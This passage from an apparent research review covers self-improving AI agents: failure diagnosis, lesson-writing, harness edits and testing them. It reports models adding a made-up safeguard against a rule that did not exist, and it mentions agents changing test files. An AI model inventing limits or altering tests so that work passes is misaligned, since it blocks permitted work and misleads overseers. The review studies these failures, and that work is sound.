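These reviews assess the quality of work, not which action caused a failure. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) come closer to identifying causes in *My FAULT*. They trained a small Qwen model to diagnose its own completed runs in a text-based household game and quote the step where each error occurred. They then turned the diagnoses into a penalty for each step that also depended on how strongly that type of error was associated with failure.

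To check the penalties, Zhu and colleagues ranked the steps of each failed run from most to least penalised and noted where the step that a separate language model had chosen as decisive appeared. A run scores 1 if that step comes first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. The average was 0.494, compared with 0.266 for a random ranking. The model's diagnoses of its own runs therefore contained useful information, at least as judged by the separate model. Zhu and colleagues did not replay the runs to verify the causes. They also did not test the trained model on another agent's failures, so it is unclear whether it diagnoses its own runs better or worse than another agent's.

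## Two tests in which there was no mistake to correct

Most of the judges described so far read failed runs, so there was usually a mistake to find. A self-improving agent also has to recognise when nothing needs to change. The two GPT-6 judges in the study by Shen and colleagues reported mistakes in most of the successful runs they read, but they may have been right, because a successful run can still contain mistakes.

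Two studies from 2026 avoid this problem by using cases where the right response is to change nothing. In the first study nothing failed, and in the second a sound decision failed by chance. Both studies give a model the record of a run it did not carry out, so they test how models draw conclusions from records rather than what an agent knows about its own actions.

### A safeguard against breaking a rule that did not exist

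Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Guardrails*, showed models the records of a simple board game. Each record lists four moves to squares between A1 and D4, with a tag for each move that marks it as legal or illegal. The model reads twelve records and chooses from four safeguards:

- P repairs badly written moves.
- Q adds notes to the agent's view of the board.
- R blocks moves that leave the board.
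- S blocks a "special-rule violation".

The prompt does not explain the special rule. In the game's code, S blocks only illegal castling (castling is a move borrowed from chess), and the program that generates the moves cannot produce an illegal castling move. When every move is legal, the right answer is to add no safeguards, which the prompt explicitly allows. The researchers did not need a judge because a program can check whether any violation occurred.

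They tested five models, each of which had 12 attempts with each kind of record.

| Records | Runs in which the model added S |
|---|---|
| All moves legal, no square repeated within a game | 0 of 60 |
| All moves legal, a square repeated in three to five of the twelve games | 15 of 60 |
| Four games with a real castling violation | 60 of 60 |

In one of the 15 runs, GLM-5.1 answered that playing B2 three times in the same game, as the agent had done, "violates the special rule that a cell cannot be played twice". The game has no such rule, and the record marked all three moves as legal.

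GLM-5.1 produced 11 of the 15 false safeguards in its 12 attempts. Qwen3.7-Max produced three, DeepSeek V4 Pro produced one, and the other two models produced none. When Wang and colleagues later tried three more models, they got two false safeguards in 36 attempts. The overall rate of 25% therefore describes hardly any of the models, because one almost always made this mistake and most of the others rarely or never did.

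### Three conditions for inventing the rule

Wang and colleagues then varied the records and the prompt to find out what caused the mistake. They found three conditions, and removing any one reduced the number of false safeguards to zero.

When the researchers planted a repeated square in exactly four of the twelve games, the models added S in 13 of 60 runs. They never added it in 180 runs with other patterns, such as moves that all fell in one column, along a diagonal or in the corners. The models seem to have borrowed a rule from games they knew. Many board games forbid moving to an occupied square, and chess has a rule about repeated positions, but few games have a rule about corners.

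The models also added S only when the game could have had rules they had not seen. When Wang and colleagues put a note in the records stating that the legality tags covered every rule of the game, no model added S in 60 runs.

Finally, models added S only when the prompt implied that something had gone wrong. The original prompt called the records "failing games" and asked for safeguards that would remove the failures, while a neutral version called them "logged games" and asked for whatever safeguards they warranted. No model added S in 60 runs with the neutral version. GLM-5.1 still noticed the repeated squares, but now treated them as a sign of poor play and suggested adding notes to the agent's view of the board.

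GLM-5.1's original answer presented a guess as a fact and did not point out that the prompt contradicted itself by describing the games as failing although every move was legal. One could still defend the guess, because the prompt also mentioned a special rule without explaining it, and someone who trusted the prompt might well guess that the repeated squares broke that rule. A self-improving agent could easily face the same situation if its instructions tell it to fix failures but the latest batch of runs contains none that an edit could prevent.

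The controls mainly show what changes GLM-5.1's behaviour, because that model produced 23 of the 28 false safeguards in the two sets of runs with repeated squares. Finding none in 60 runs is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.

It is hard to construct a test case with nothing to fix. In another of the group's experiments, models chose defences against hidden malicious instructions, and they added defences to supposedly harmless records in 59 of 60 runs. The researchers then found that some of the harmless text contained real attack strings, so a defence was justified. After they corrected this and a second flaw, models added defences in 12 of 60 runs with security-related words and 9 of 60 with ordinary words, with no clear difference between the two. The board game avoids this problem because a program decides what counts as a violation.

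### Why the loop never removes it

Wang and colleagues built a loop in which the model proposes additions and a program scores the result by the share of games without a failure. The loop accepts any addition that does not lower the score, and every accepted safeguard stays, so the loop can keep a useless safeguard even though it tests each edit.

With twelve legal games, the score is already 12 out of 12. Adding the safeguard S doesn't change the score, so the loop accepts it. Removing S wouldn't change the score either, so even in a loop that allowed removals, the score would never be a reason to remove it. S was in place in 1 of 60 runs after the first round, and in 8, 10 and 11 after the next three.

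The prompt in this loop did not describe the games as failing, and it showed the perfect score in every round. In a single proposal, a neutral prompt had been enough to prevent the mistake. Wang and colleagues suggest that repeatedly asking a model what to add puts similar pressure on it to find something. The effect depended on the model. DeepSeek V4 Flash had never added S in a single proposal but added it in 5 of its 12 loops. GLM-5.1 also added it in 5 of 12, which was fewer than before.

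A stricter loop accepts an addition only if the score rises. It rejects S when the model proposes S alone, but not when the model proposes S along with useful edits. Suppose four of the twelve games contain real failures that P and R can fix. Adding P and R raises the score from 8 to 12, and so does adding P, R and S. In 2 of 60 runs, S entered the harness this way. The loop had the same difficulty as Agentic Harness Engineering, where one score reflects several edits.

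The researchers also tried a rule that required evidence for each safeguard. The model had to name a game with a failure that the safeguard would prevent, and a program checked the claim. S never passed the check in 60 runs, while P and R always did. GLM-5.1 tried to justify S by citing a game in which the agent had moved to D1 twice, but the program rejected the claim.

Few developers have a program that can recognise every real failure. A requirement that is easier to check is that a new safeguard must have blocked something in at least one recorded run. *Evo²* has a similar rule, which gives an edit no credit unless the mechanism it added ran. The requirement would expose a safeguard that never blocks anything, but it would miss one that blocks actions it should allow.

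Asking the model to reconsider may also help. In a separate simulated task, models removed a useless component 88% of the time when the researchers just gave them a second look at the harness, and 94% of the time when they had an accurate list of how much each component had helped. But when the list wrongly showed no benefit from a useful repair, they deleted that repair 96% of the time. They seem to have trusted the list instead of checking whether the repair was needed, so an agent that misjudges the effects of its edits could remove the good ones.

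In the board game, the false safeguard did no harm because S blocks only castling. An agent that writes its own code would probably have built the safeguard GLM-5.1 described, which blocks repeated squares and would have stopped legal moves. A loop might then detect a lower score, unless the usual variation between runs hid the drop.

### How ReasoningBank writes lessons

Agents can also change their behaviour by saving written lessons. Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, describe one way to do this:

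1. After each task, the agent's model reads the run and judges whether it succeeded, without seeing the correct answer.
2. If it judges the run a success, it receives an instruction to explain why the approach worked. If it judges the run a failure, a different instruction tells it to work out why the run failed and how to prevent this in future.
3. The model writes up to three lessons, each with a title, a short description and the advice itself.
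4. The system adds the lessons to its memory and never deletes any.
5. Before a new task, the system finds the most similar earlier task and puts its lessons into the agent's prompt.

Many earlier systems saved only successful runs, but Ouyang and colleagues argue that failures are also a valuable source of lessons. On 187 online shopping tasks, an agent with lessons only from successes succeeded 46.5% of the time, and one that also had lessons from failures succeeded 49.7% of the time. The difference is six tasks, which is small enough to arise between two runs of the same agent.

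The model judged its own runs correctly 72.7% of the time on these tasks. It may therefore have received the instruction for failures after some successful runs, and so been told to explain a failure that never happened. To see how much such errors matter, Ouyang and colleagues replaced the model's judgments with artificial ones of known accuracy. The agent's success rate was about the same at any accuracy between 70% and 90%, and highest with perfect judgments. Yan and Lee (2026) conclude in *ReasoningBank*, a Google blog post about the method, that self-judgment need not be perfectly accurate.

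Even when a run is correctly judged a failure, the agent may have made the best possible decision. The model then receives the instruction for failures, which is to prevent something that was only bad luck.

### Judging a decision by how it turned out

Psychologists call the human version of this problem outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by its result even when the result is no evidence of whether the decision was sound. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions on a scale from −3 to 3. In one case, a physician decides to perform a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. The physician knew the same facts and made the same choice in both versions of the case, yet the average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05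 when the man died.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated this experiment with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. The average ratings of successful and failed operations differed by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, a large effect. Among people who said that outcomes should not count, the ratings still differed by 0.64 standard deviations.

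Baron and Hershey point out that it is often reasonable to use outcomes when judging a decision. If you don't know how many cards in a deck are red, you can learn something about the rest by drawing a few. But if you know that the deck is an ordinary one, and you put each card back and shuffle, you learn nothing about the deck from another draw. A fair test of outcome bias therefore has to state the odds, as the medical cases did.

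### One failure against a long record

In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) applied the same idea to lessons written by language models. The study uses 256 synthetic worlds. Each is a routine task, such as exporting data or sending invoices, that an agent can do with either of two tools. The tools cost the same, but one succeeds 80% to 93% of the time and the other 50% to 70%. A log shows how often each tool succeeded in its last 180 to 365 runs.

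One test goes as follows:

1. Nakayashiki scripts a previous run in which an agent reads the log and calls one of the tools. The script assigns the outcome, either a success or a temporary error.
2. A model reads this run and writes a lesson from it, following ReasoningBank's published instruction for that outcome with two small changes.
3. A new session of the same model, called the reader, sees the log, the result of the previous run and one saved note. It then chooses which tool to call first in the next run.

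The note is the lesson, a lesson written from the same decision with the opposite outcome, an irrelevant fact about the task, or an unexplained order to use the worse tool. The study covers eleven models and about 90,000 choices. Nakayashiki fixed and published the design before collecting the data.

In a sample world, the task is to export sales records. One tool, Ellery, succeeded in 202 of its last 240 runs (84.2%), and the other, Zanric, succeeded in 145 of 240 (60.4%). Ellery then fails once with a temporary error. This is unsurprising, because Ellery fails about one time in six. Its record is now 202 successes in 241 runs (83.8%), still far above Zanric's. Ellery would need to fail 95 times in a row, counting this one, before its record fell below Zanric's 60.4%.

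The agent should therefore use Ellery again. Switching to Zanric would raise the chance of failure from about 16% to about 40%. The lesson cannot change this calculation, because the reader can see everything its writer saw about the tools.

### A lesson that changed the next choice

The table shows how often the readers chose the worse tool when the previous run had used the better one. The figures are averages across the eleven models.

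| Saved note | After a success | After a chance failure |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant fact | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Lesson written from the success | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Lesson written from the failure | 0.2% | 11.6% |

Neither the failure alone nor the lesson alone had much effect on the readers. They made worse choices when they saw that the better tool had just failed and also had the lesson written from that failure.

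Nakayashiki's main measure, the interaction, is how much more the previous outcome affects the rate of worse choices with a lesson than with an irrelevant fact. With the lesson written from the run the reader was told about, the rate rises from 0.1% after a success to 11.6% after a failure, an increase of 11.5 percentage points. With an irrelevant fact, it rises by 0.3 points. The interaction is therefore 11.2 points, with a 95% interval from 9.7 to 12.6.

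Some of the lessons that misled readers were sensible advice. In one world, the better of two backup tools failed, and Qwen 3.8 Max wrote that an agent in this position should immediately try the other tool "in the same run". That is a reasonable way to recover from an error, but the reader applied it at the start of the next run, where nothing had failed yet, and chose the worse tool. In another world, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote, "One failure is expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)", and advised the agent to keep using the more reliable tool, which its reader did.

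The study therefore doesn't show how often the writers misunderstood why a run had failed. Some may have blamed a sound decision, and others may have given sensible advice that the reader misapplied. The lesson also repeats that the run failed, which might have influenced readers regardless of the advice. Nakayashiki suggests testing a note that records the failure as a plain fact.

The effect varied greatly between models. It was clear in six: Qwen 3.8 Max (+0.352), DeepSeek V4 Pro (+0.277), Mistral Large 4 (+0.166), Gemini 3.8 Flash and Kimi K3 (both +0.125), and Grok 4.7 (+0.105). Qwen and DeepSeek together account for half the average. The other five stayed below the 0.10 bound that Nakayashiki had set in advance. Three of them, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, never chose the worse tool in the cases this measure uses. Claude Haiku 5.5 (+0.047) and GPT-6 Luna (+0.031)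 probably showed small effects. Each model read only its own lessons, so it is unclear whether the better models wrote better lessons or read them more carefully.

A model that resisted direct orders could still be misled by its own lessons. Kimi K3 never followed the unexplained order to use the worse tool in 1,024 attempts, but after a chance failure it chose that tool in 12.5% of runs when it had its own lesson. A developer who tests an agent's memory only by planting bad instructions could miss this weakness.

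### When a recent failure is good evidence

In half of the worlds, the log included a sentence explaining that failures were "independent one-off events". The interaction was +0.042 in those worlds and +0.181 in the others. Most of the effect therefore comes from worlds in which the reader had some reason to think one failure might predict another.

Tools often fail for reasons that last, such as an expired password or a server that is down. Suppose such a fault makes every call to Ellery fail, and there was a 10% chance that Ellery developed one before the previous run. Suppose also that nobody has repaired it. Without a fault, Ellery works 84% of the time, so the probability that the previous run would fail was 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.16 = 0.244. Given that it failed, the probability of a fault is 0.10/0.244, or 41%. Ellery's chance of success in the next run is then 0.59 × 0.84, or about 50%,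 so Zanric's 60% is now better. If the initial chance of a fault was only 2%, the same calculation gives Ellery about 75%, and the agent should stay with it.

A long record does not prevent this kind of mistake, because it shows how often the tool works on average, not whether it is working now. Choosing the worse tool was therefore a clear error only in the worlds where the log ruled out lasting faults. But a lasting fault was fairly unlikely even without the extra sentence, because the prompt described the log as stable for months and both tools as working that day.

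The possibility of a fault also can't explain why the lesson mattered. Readers given an irrelevant fact knew about the same failure and had the same reason to suspect a fault, but they almost never switched. The lesson added no evidence about the tools, but its readers might not have realised this, because the prompt told them only that the notes came from earlier runs. They could reasonably have assumed that the lesson summarised more experience than the log contained.

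Agents usually have much less information than these readers. If an agent has no record and treats every success rate as equally likely, its estimate falls from 50% to 33% after one failure. In the example, the same method lowers Ellery's estimate only from 83.9% to 83.5%. An agent that has used a tool only once or twice should therefore give a failure more weight. It also has less evidence to check a lesson against, and Nakayashiki did not test whether readers without a log rely on lessons more.

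### Lucky successes

Luck can also make a bad decision look good. In other scripted runs, the agent used the worse tool and it happened to work. An agent that learned from such a run might adopt the worse tool permanently.

This hardly ever happened. After a lucky success, readers chose the worse tool in 0.4% of runs with the lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant fact. The interaction was +0.002. DeepSeek V4 Pro was a possible exception, choosing the worse tool in 8 of 256 worlds with the lesson and in none with the irrelevant fact.

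One explanation is that ReasoningBank gives the model different instructions for successes and failures. After a failure, the model has to say what went wrong and make a recommendation, which encourages it to suggest a change. After a success, it only has to explain why the run worked, even though the log still shows that the other tool is better. The scripts may also have contributed. In them, the agent says it chose the better tool because it is more reliable, but gives no reason for choosing the worse one. A model might copy a bad choice more often if the run included a persuasive reason for it.

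### Changing the instruction

Nakayashiki tried two ways of making the lessons less dependent on luck. The first adds three sentences to ReasoningBank's instructions, telling the model to judge the decision only by what the agent knew at the time, not to treat one outcome as proof, and to recommend a different action only if the decision was unsound. The second uses one neutral instruction for both successes and failures, and invites the model to answer that nothing needs to change.

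The first remedy reduced the rate of worse choices after a chance failure from 11.6% to 7.5%, and the second reduced it to 3.1%. The next table gives the results for the six models with a clear effect.

| Model | Original instructions | With the three sentences | Neutral instruction | Irrelevant fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
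| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 0.0% |

The three sentences clearly helped Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek. The neutral instruction helped every model except Mistral, but it both uses neutral wording and adds the option to change nothing, so we can't tell which was responsible. Wang and colleagues found that neutral wording alone was enough to stop false safeguards in single proposals, but their original prompt already offered the option to change nothing.

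The practical harm from these lessons is uncertain. In the sales example, choosing Zanric 11 percentage points more often would lower the success rate of the next run by less than three points, and only after a failure. But each reader saw one lesson once and named a tool without running it. In a real agent, lessons accumulate, the system has to select among them, and each new run can produce more. A mistaken lesson might then reinforce itself, or later successes might correct it. Nakayashiki did not run a full self-improvement loop, and the synthetic worlds cannot show how often real agents face such choices.

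The remedies could also make agents too reluctant to learn. Every failure in the study was a temporary error that gave no new information about the tool. If an agent's password has expired, the right lesson from a single failure may be to stop using the tool until someone renews it. A model that has just read that one outcome proves nothing, or that it may leave everything unchanged, might not write down that lesson. Testing this would require mixing chance failures with lasting faults and scoring both unnecessary and missed changes.

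## Whether better diagnosis makes agents improve more

*BenchTrace* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents diagnose mistakes separately from how well they avoid them. Agents were more likely to avoid a mistake when their model had correctly diagnosed an earlier example of it. But of the two models in the study, the better one at diagnosis did not avoid more mistakes. Other experiments suggest that a developer can get much of the benefit by testing edits and keeping those that help, without knowing why they help. Such tests take many runs, however, and a good diagnosis can greatly reduce the number needed.

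### Separate tests of diagnosis and improvement

BenchTrace contains 1,821 records of flawed runs in six environments, including text adventures, household tasks and web shopping. The runs come from several models and kinds of agent, so the model being tested often reads another system's record. Two AI annotators labelled the failures, and a human expert settled disagreements about the serious ones.

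In the first test, a model has to judge whether the run could have gone better and identify which steps went wrong. It is then told which steps contained the errors and has to explain what went wrong in them.

| Question | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Could the run have gone better? (accuracy) | 94.9% | 94.1% |
| Which steps went wrong? (overlap with the labels, 0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| What type of failure was it? (accuracy) | 45.1% | 55.8% |
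| What exactly went wrong? (judge's score, 0 to 1) | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Both models answered all three questions correctly in sequence on fewer than 30% of the records. Their high scores on the first question mean little, because every record contains a labelled failure and a model that always answered "yes" should score 100%. Huang and colleagues give no chance baseline for identifying the type of failure. For travel planning, which has four types, Qwen3-32B identified the correct one 25% of the time, about what guessing would achieve.

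The second test measures whether an agent learns from a failure. The agent first processes a past run that contains a type of failure, sometimes followed by four or nine runs without it. Huang and colleagues then place the agent in a saved run, at the point just before a similar failure, and let it continue. The avoidance rate is the share of cases in which the agent doesn't repeat the failure.

The table compares a baseline agent that remembers nothing from earlier runs with the average of six methods that save past runs, lessons or revised prompts. The score is the average progress on the task.

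| Model and environment | Avoidance, no memory | Avoidance, six methods | Score, no memory | Score, six methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, text adventures | 30.1% | 34.1% | 23.5% | 23.9% |
| GPT-4.1, text adventures | 31.3% | 29.4% | 25.5% | 27.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, household tasks | 15.4% | 20.7% | 50.7% | 53.8% |
| GPT-4.1, household tasks | 18.5% | 21.7% | 49.3% | 55.3% |

GPT-4.1 was better than Qwen at diagnosis in both environments. With memory, its scores rose more than Qwen's, but its avoidance rate rose less, and fell in the text adventures. Two models and two environments are too few to establish how diagnosis and improvement are related.

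An agent can also do better overall while avoiding a particular failure less often. In a grid-navigation game, one memory method raised Qwen's win rate from 4.9% to 33.5% while its avoidance rate fell from 24.0% to 14.6%.

Avoidance in the text adventures was usually lower after nine further runs than after none. Huang and colleagues conclude that agents forget early lessons, but these figures don't show forgetting. Avoidance also fell, from 23.3% to 8.3%, for the agent without memory, which had no lessons to forget. The six methods' average lead over that agent grew from about 10 points with no further runs to 14 points with nine.

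### A correct location with a wrong diagnosis

The best evidence that diagnosis matters comes from comparing individual cases. For failures confined to a single step, agents avoided 48.5% of mistakes when the model had fully diagnosed the earlier example, and 37.3% when it had not.

The published counts imply that the model found the right steps but misdiagnosed the failure in 382 cases, and that agents avoided the mistake in only about 21% of these. When the model did not find the right steps, agents avoided the mistake in about 40% of cases. Huang and colleagues suggest that pointing an agent to the right steps but explaining the failure wrongly can mislead it.

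These comparisons mix environments with different baselines. Without memory, Qwen3-32B avoided 58% of the target failures in web shopping but only 15% in household tasks. If correct diagnoses were more common in shopping, they would be associated with higher avoidance even without any effect on the agent's behavior. Comparing cases within each environment, or giving some agents a correct diagnosis and others a wrong one, would help isolate the effect of correct diagnosis.

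A 2023 study by Gladys Tyen and colleagues suggested that the main difficulty was locating mistakes. Language models were poor at finding the first mistake in a chain of reasoning but corrected many mistakes when given their location. In these experiments, a model rewrote the faulty step and continued from there. Later work on agents is less encouraging. BenchTrace gives models the correct steps before asking for the diagnosis, but their diagnoses are still often wrong. Most of the repairs that *DoVer* tried at a suspected step also failed.

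### Weaker models can write equally useful edits

Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, separated the model that edits a harness from the model that uses it. The edits were reusable instructions called skills and, on one benchmark, also prompts and memories. The loop scored each task before the editor saw the result, so an edit could help only on later tasks.

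The researchers tested seven editing models on the same three agents. The average gains from the best and worst editors differed by at most 3.1 percentage points on any benchmark. No editor was consistently best. Qwen3-235B's edits produced the largest gain on SWE-bench Verified (8.2 points) but the smallest on MCP-Atlas, a test of tool use (0.6 points). On SkillsBench, which tests the use of skills, edits by the small Qwen3.5-9B produced a gain of 3.8 points, compared with 2.3 for those by Claude Opus 4.6.

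The agents that used the edits differed much more. The next table shows each agent's largest percentage-point gain with any of three editors, and its original success rate in brackets.

| Agent's model | SWE-bench Verified | MCP-Atlas | SkillsBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | +4.4 (from 3.6%) | +1.0 (from 3.6%) | +5.8 (from 0.0%) |
| Qwen3-235B | +19.3 (from 20.7%) | +4.3 (from 25.0%) | +1.1 (from 4.7%) |
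| GPT-OSS-120B | +15.8 (from 26.2%) | +7.0 (from 28.0%) | +7.0 (from 0.0%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +2.4 (from 66.0%) | +3.6 (from 42.4%) | +15.1 (from 5.8%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.8 (from 73.2%) | +3.2 (from 54.0%) | +3.5 (from 24.4%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +2.6 (from 74.2%) | +3.6 (from 61.0%) | +5.8 (from 25.6%) |

On each benchmark, a mid-strength model gained the most. Lin and colleagues suggest that the strongest models had less room to improve. That is plausible on SWE-bench but not on SkillsBench, where Opus originally failed three-quarters of the tasks. The pattern on SkillsBench is also irregular, since the weakest model gained as much as Opus.

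Weak models often failed to use the edits at all, and an accurate lesson is of little use to them until they can follow it. On SkillsBench, Qwen3-32B loaded a skill in 25% of its runs, compared with 96% for Opus. After loading one, Qwen3-32B followed it in 14% of runs and Opus in 76%. Qwen3-235B loaded skills as often as Opus but followed them in only 35% of runs.

### Does this mean that diagnosis matters little?

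The experiment compared editors of different general ability and did not score their diagnoses. The small model may have been as good as the large one at diagnosing the failures that mattered.

Some failures may need only a coarse diagnosis. In one SkillsBench task, for example, Opus left out a step that filters the data. Qwen3.5-9B and Opus each wrote a skill with essentially the same procedure, and the agent succeeded with either one. The habit of changing test files, described in *One Recipe, Many Harnesses*, was also easy to recognise.

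*Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) explains that an editor that reads only one failed run can't tell one-off slips from lasting flaws in the harness, so it helps to look for patterns across runs. Many of the systems the paper reviews group failures from different runs or compare successful runs with failed ones. The paper also cites an experiment in which an editor that saw only scores or short summaries made little progress, while one that could search the full records of many runs found recurring problems. An editor may therefore need to know what usually goes wrong, but not which step was decisive in each run.

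The small differences between editors may also be partly noise. The SkillsBench percentages are consistent with 86 tasks run once each, so the 2.3-point difference between Qwen3.5-9B's edits and Qwen3-235B's is about two tasks per agent. A real difference of that size would be hard to detect, but it would matter for a strong agent that gains only three points in total.

Finally, code that overrides an agent's actions can do more harm than a badly written skill, which the agent can ignore. *Harness-R1* tested editors that write such code. On household tasks, the code written by Gemini 3.5 Flash lowered an agent's success rate from 41.6% to 35.4%. In the worst batch, the code forced the agent to put down the first of two objects before finding the second, and successes fell from seven in ten to none. *Harness-R1* describes this as a plausible diagnosis that led to an overly aggressive edit.

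### Keeping edits according to their results

Knowing why an edit helps may be unnecessary if a test can show that it does. Four recent systems rely on this idea to different degrees.

| System | What it edits | How results decide |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Harness | The harness | Success must rise on at least one of two task sets and fall on neither |
| Self-Regression-Test | A library of skills | The edited skill must pass tests based on its past behaviour |
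| Harness-R1 | Code around the agent | During training, the editor's reward is the change in the agent's score |
| Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents | The agent's weights | The target problem must clearly shrink on reserved tasks, with no clear fall in completed tasks |

*Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the same model to attempt tasks, diagnose groups of similar failures and propose several small edits. The model proposes edits using records from one set of tasks, without access to records from a second set. Self-Harness then tests each edit on both sets, usually with two attempts per task. An edit that gains five successes on the first set but loses one on the second is rejected, even though the total rises. All the edits that pass are merged.

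The final harnesses did better on both sets for all nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks. Overall gains ranged from 3.5 to 40.6 points. The largest was GLM-5's rise from 44.4% to 85.0% on AppWorld, which simulates phone and web apps. But the second set helped decide which edits to keep, so its scores are probably somewhat too high. A third set, used only once at the end, would give a fairer estimate.

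*Self-Regression-Test* (Yi, Qian and colleagues, 2026) focuses on what an edit to a skill might break. A language model turns the skill's past runs into about eight tests. Some check the answer, some check that the agent took a necessary step, and others check that it did not repeat a known mistake. The system accepts an edit that passes every test and immediately rejects one if the critical tests it fails make up more than half of the suite. Otherwise, the system shows the editor which tests failed and allows up to three attempts to repair the edit.

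In 12 combinations of benchmark and editing method, this raised accuracy on old tasks by 8.3 to 11.4 points and lowered accuracy on new tasks by 0.8 to 1.5 points. It took about 14% more computation. The tests have to stay fixed during repairs. Of the repaired skills that passed, 9% lowered performance on old tasks when the tests were fixed, compared with 24% when the system wrote new tests for each candidate.

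Harness-R1 trains a 9B editor model on the results of its edits. The editor reads the agent's failures from a batch of tasks and writes code that can advise the agent, block an action or help the agent recover. The agent then repeats the whole batch, including the tasks it had passed, so regressions lower the editor's reward. The editor tries eight edits for each batch and learns to favour those that score best. After training, it writes an edit without testing it first.

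On three benchmarks, the trained editor raised the average success rate of a Qwen3.5-9B agent from 44.3% to 53.6%. GLM-5.2, a much larger model prompted without training, reached 48.8%, the best result for any prompted editor. The same 9B model scored 46.4% after learning only from examples of good edits, so learning from results added about seven points.

In that comparison, the editors were scored on the same tasks whose failures they had seen. A separate test gave each editor ten failures per benchmark and applied the resulting edit to 1,270 other tasks. The trained editor's code raised success by 8.9 points, while code from Qwen3.5-397B lowered it by 4.3 points and code from DeepSeek V4 Pro lowered it by 0.4 points. The test did not include GLM-5.2.

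In the fourth system, described in *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026), a 27B Qwen agent could change its own weights, not just its harness, between sessions of simulated household tasks. The agent read its record and found that in 1,366 of 4,418 steps it had reached the reply length limit before choosing an action. After several attempts, it found a small change to one layer that shortened its replies.

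Before it could keep the edit, the agent had to compare its edited and unedited versions on 256 practice tasks it had not had access to before. The share of wasted steps fell by 6.3 points and the number of completed tasks did not clearly fall, so the agent kept the edit. Fan and colleagues then ran a separate test on new tasks, where the success rate rose from 41.6% to 45.2%, a gain of 3.6 points (95% interval 1.9 to 5.2). In three other sessions, the agent found no edit worth keeping.

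### How many runs it takes to detect a three-point gain

Suppose a developer runs the old and new versions of an agent once each on the same task. The pair scores +1 if only the new version succeeds, −1 if only the old one does, and 0 otherwise. The average over many pairs is the estimated gain.

In the final test by Fan and colleagues, 15.5% of pairs changed from failure to success and 11.9% changed the other way, for a total of 27.4%. Suppose another edit has the same total but a true gain of three points. The calculation, which treats the pairs as independent, goes as follows:

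1. The variance of one pair's score is 0.274 − 0.03² = 0.273, so its standard deviation is about 0.523.
2. The standard error of the average over n pairs is 0.523/√n.
3. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% level, the true gain has to be about 2.8 standard errors.
4. Solving 0.03 = 2.8 × 0.523/√n gives n ≈ 2,400 pairs, or 4,800 runs.

On a benchmark of 89 tasks, this means running each version about 27 times on every task. If only 12% of pairs changed, close to the rate that *WatchPoint* measured, about 1,000 pairs would be enough. Both estimates are for a single edit, so testing ten edits separately would take roughly ten times as many runs.

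Detecting a gain twice as large takes about a quarter as many runs. A loop that starts with a poor harness may therefore detect its first improvements with few runs but need many more to detect smaller ones later. Training an editor on results also takes many runs. If Harness-R1's training batches had ten tasks each, as its published examples do, one pass through its roughly 1,500 batches with eight edits per batch would take about 120,000 runs.

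### What the tests can miss

Loops that use fewer runs will sometimes accept an edit that scored well by chance. The Terminal-Bench percentages in Self-Harness imply 43 tasks in the first set and 21 in the second. If the agent had a 50% chance of solving each of a third of these tasks and always got the same result on the rest, an edit with no effect would pass the acceptance rule about 30% of the time. The loop considers several edits per round, so it would probably accept some useless ones along with those that produced the large gains. *Phantom Guardrails* showed that a false safeguard can then persist indefinitely if it does no measurable harm.

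Tests also provide little information about behaviour they don't cover. With Self-Regression-Test, a task covered by the tests got worse after 4% of accepted edits, while an uncovered task got worse after 18%. The system was much less reliable at judging edits that involved irreversible actions, such as sending an email, because it relies on tests that it can reset and run again. For these edits, the developer needs some idea of the possible effects before the agent uses them.

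A test can prevent an old mistake from being fixed. Yi and colleagues planted wrong answers in the histories of 60 skills, and the resulting tests blocked 31% of correct repairs. Removing tests that contradicted the correct answer reduced this to 8%, but that requires knowing the correct answer.

### How a diagnosis can make testing cheaper

An editor can sometimes fix an edit that fails a test if it is told what broke. In one experiment by Yi and colleagues, simply rejecting failed edits gave 57.7% accuracy on new tasks. Showing the editor which behaviour had failed and letting it try again raised accuracy to 60.9%, without doing more damage to old tasks.

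An accurate diagnosis also allows a narrower edit. Harness-R1's editor identified that an online shopping agent often bought a product before choosing the requested colour or size. It wrote code that blocked the purchase only if an option was missing or the price was over budget. Successes in a batch of ten rose from two to five, including both of the original two. An edit that controls only one kind of action has fewer ways to break other tasks, and a developer can test for those first.

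Choosing the right measure may reduce the number of runs a test needs more than any other change. In the test by Fan and colleagues, the share of wasted steps fell by 6.4 points (95% interval 5.7 to 7.1), which is about 18 standard errors from zero. The 3.6-point rise in completed tasks is only about four standard errors from zero. Precision grows with the square root of the number of runs, so detecting the drop in wasted steps should take roughly one-seventeenth as many runs as detecting the rise in completed tasks. But a shorter reply isn't valuable in itself, so the researchers still needed the larger test to show that the agent completed more tasks.

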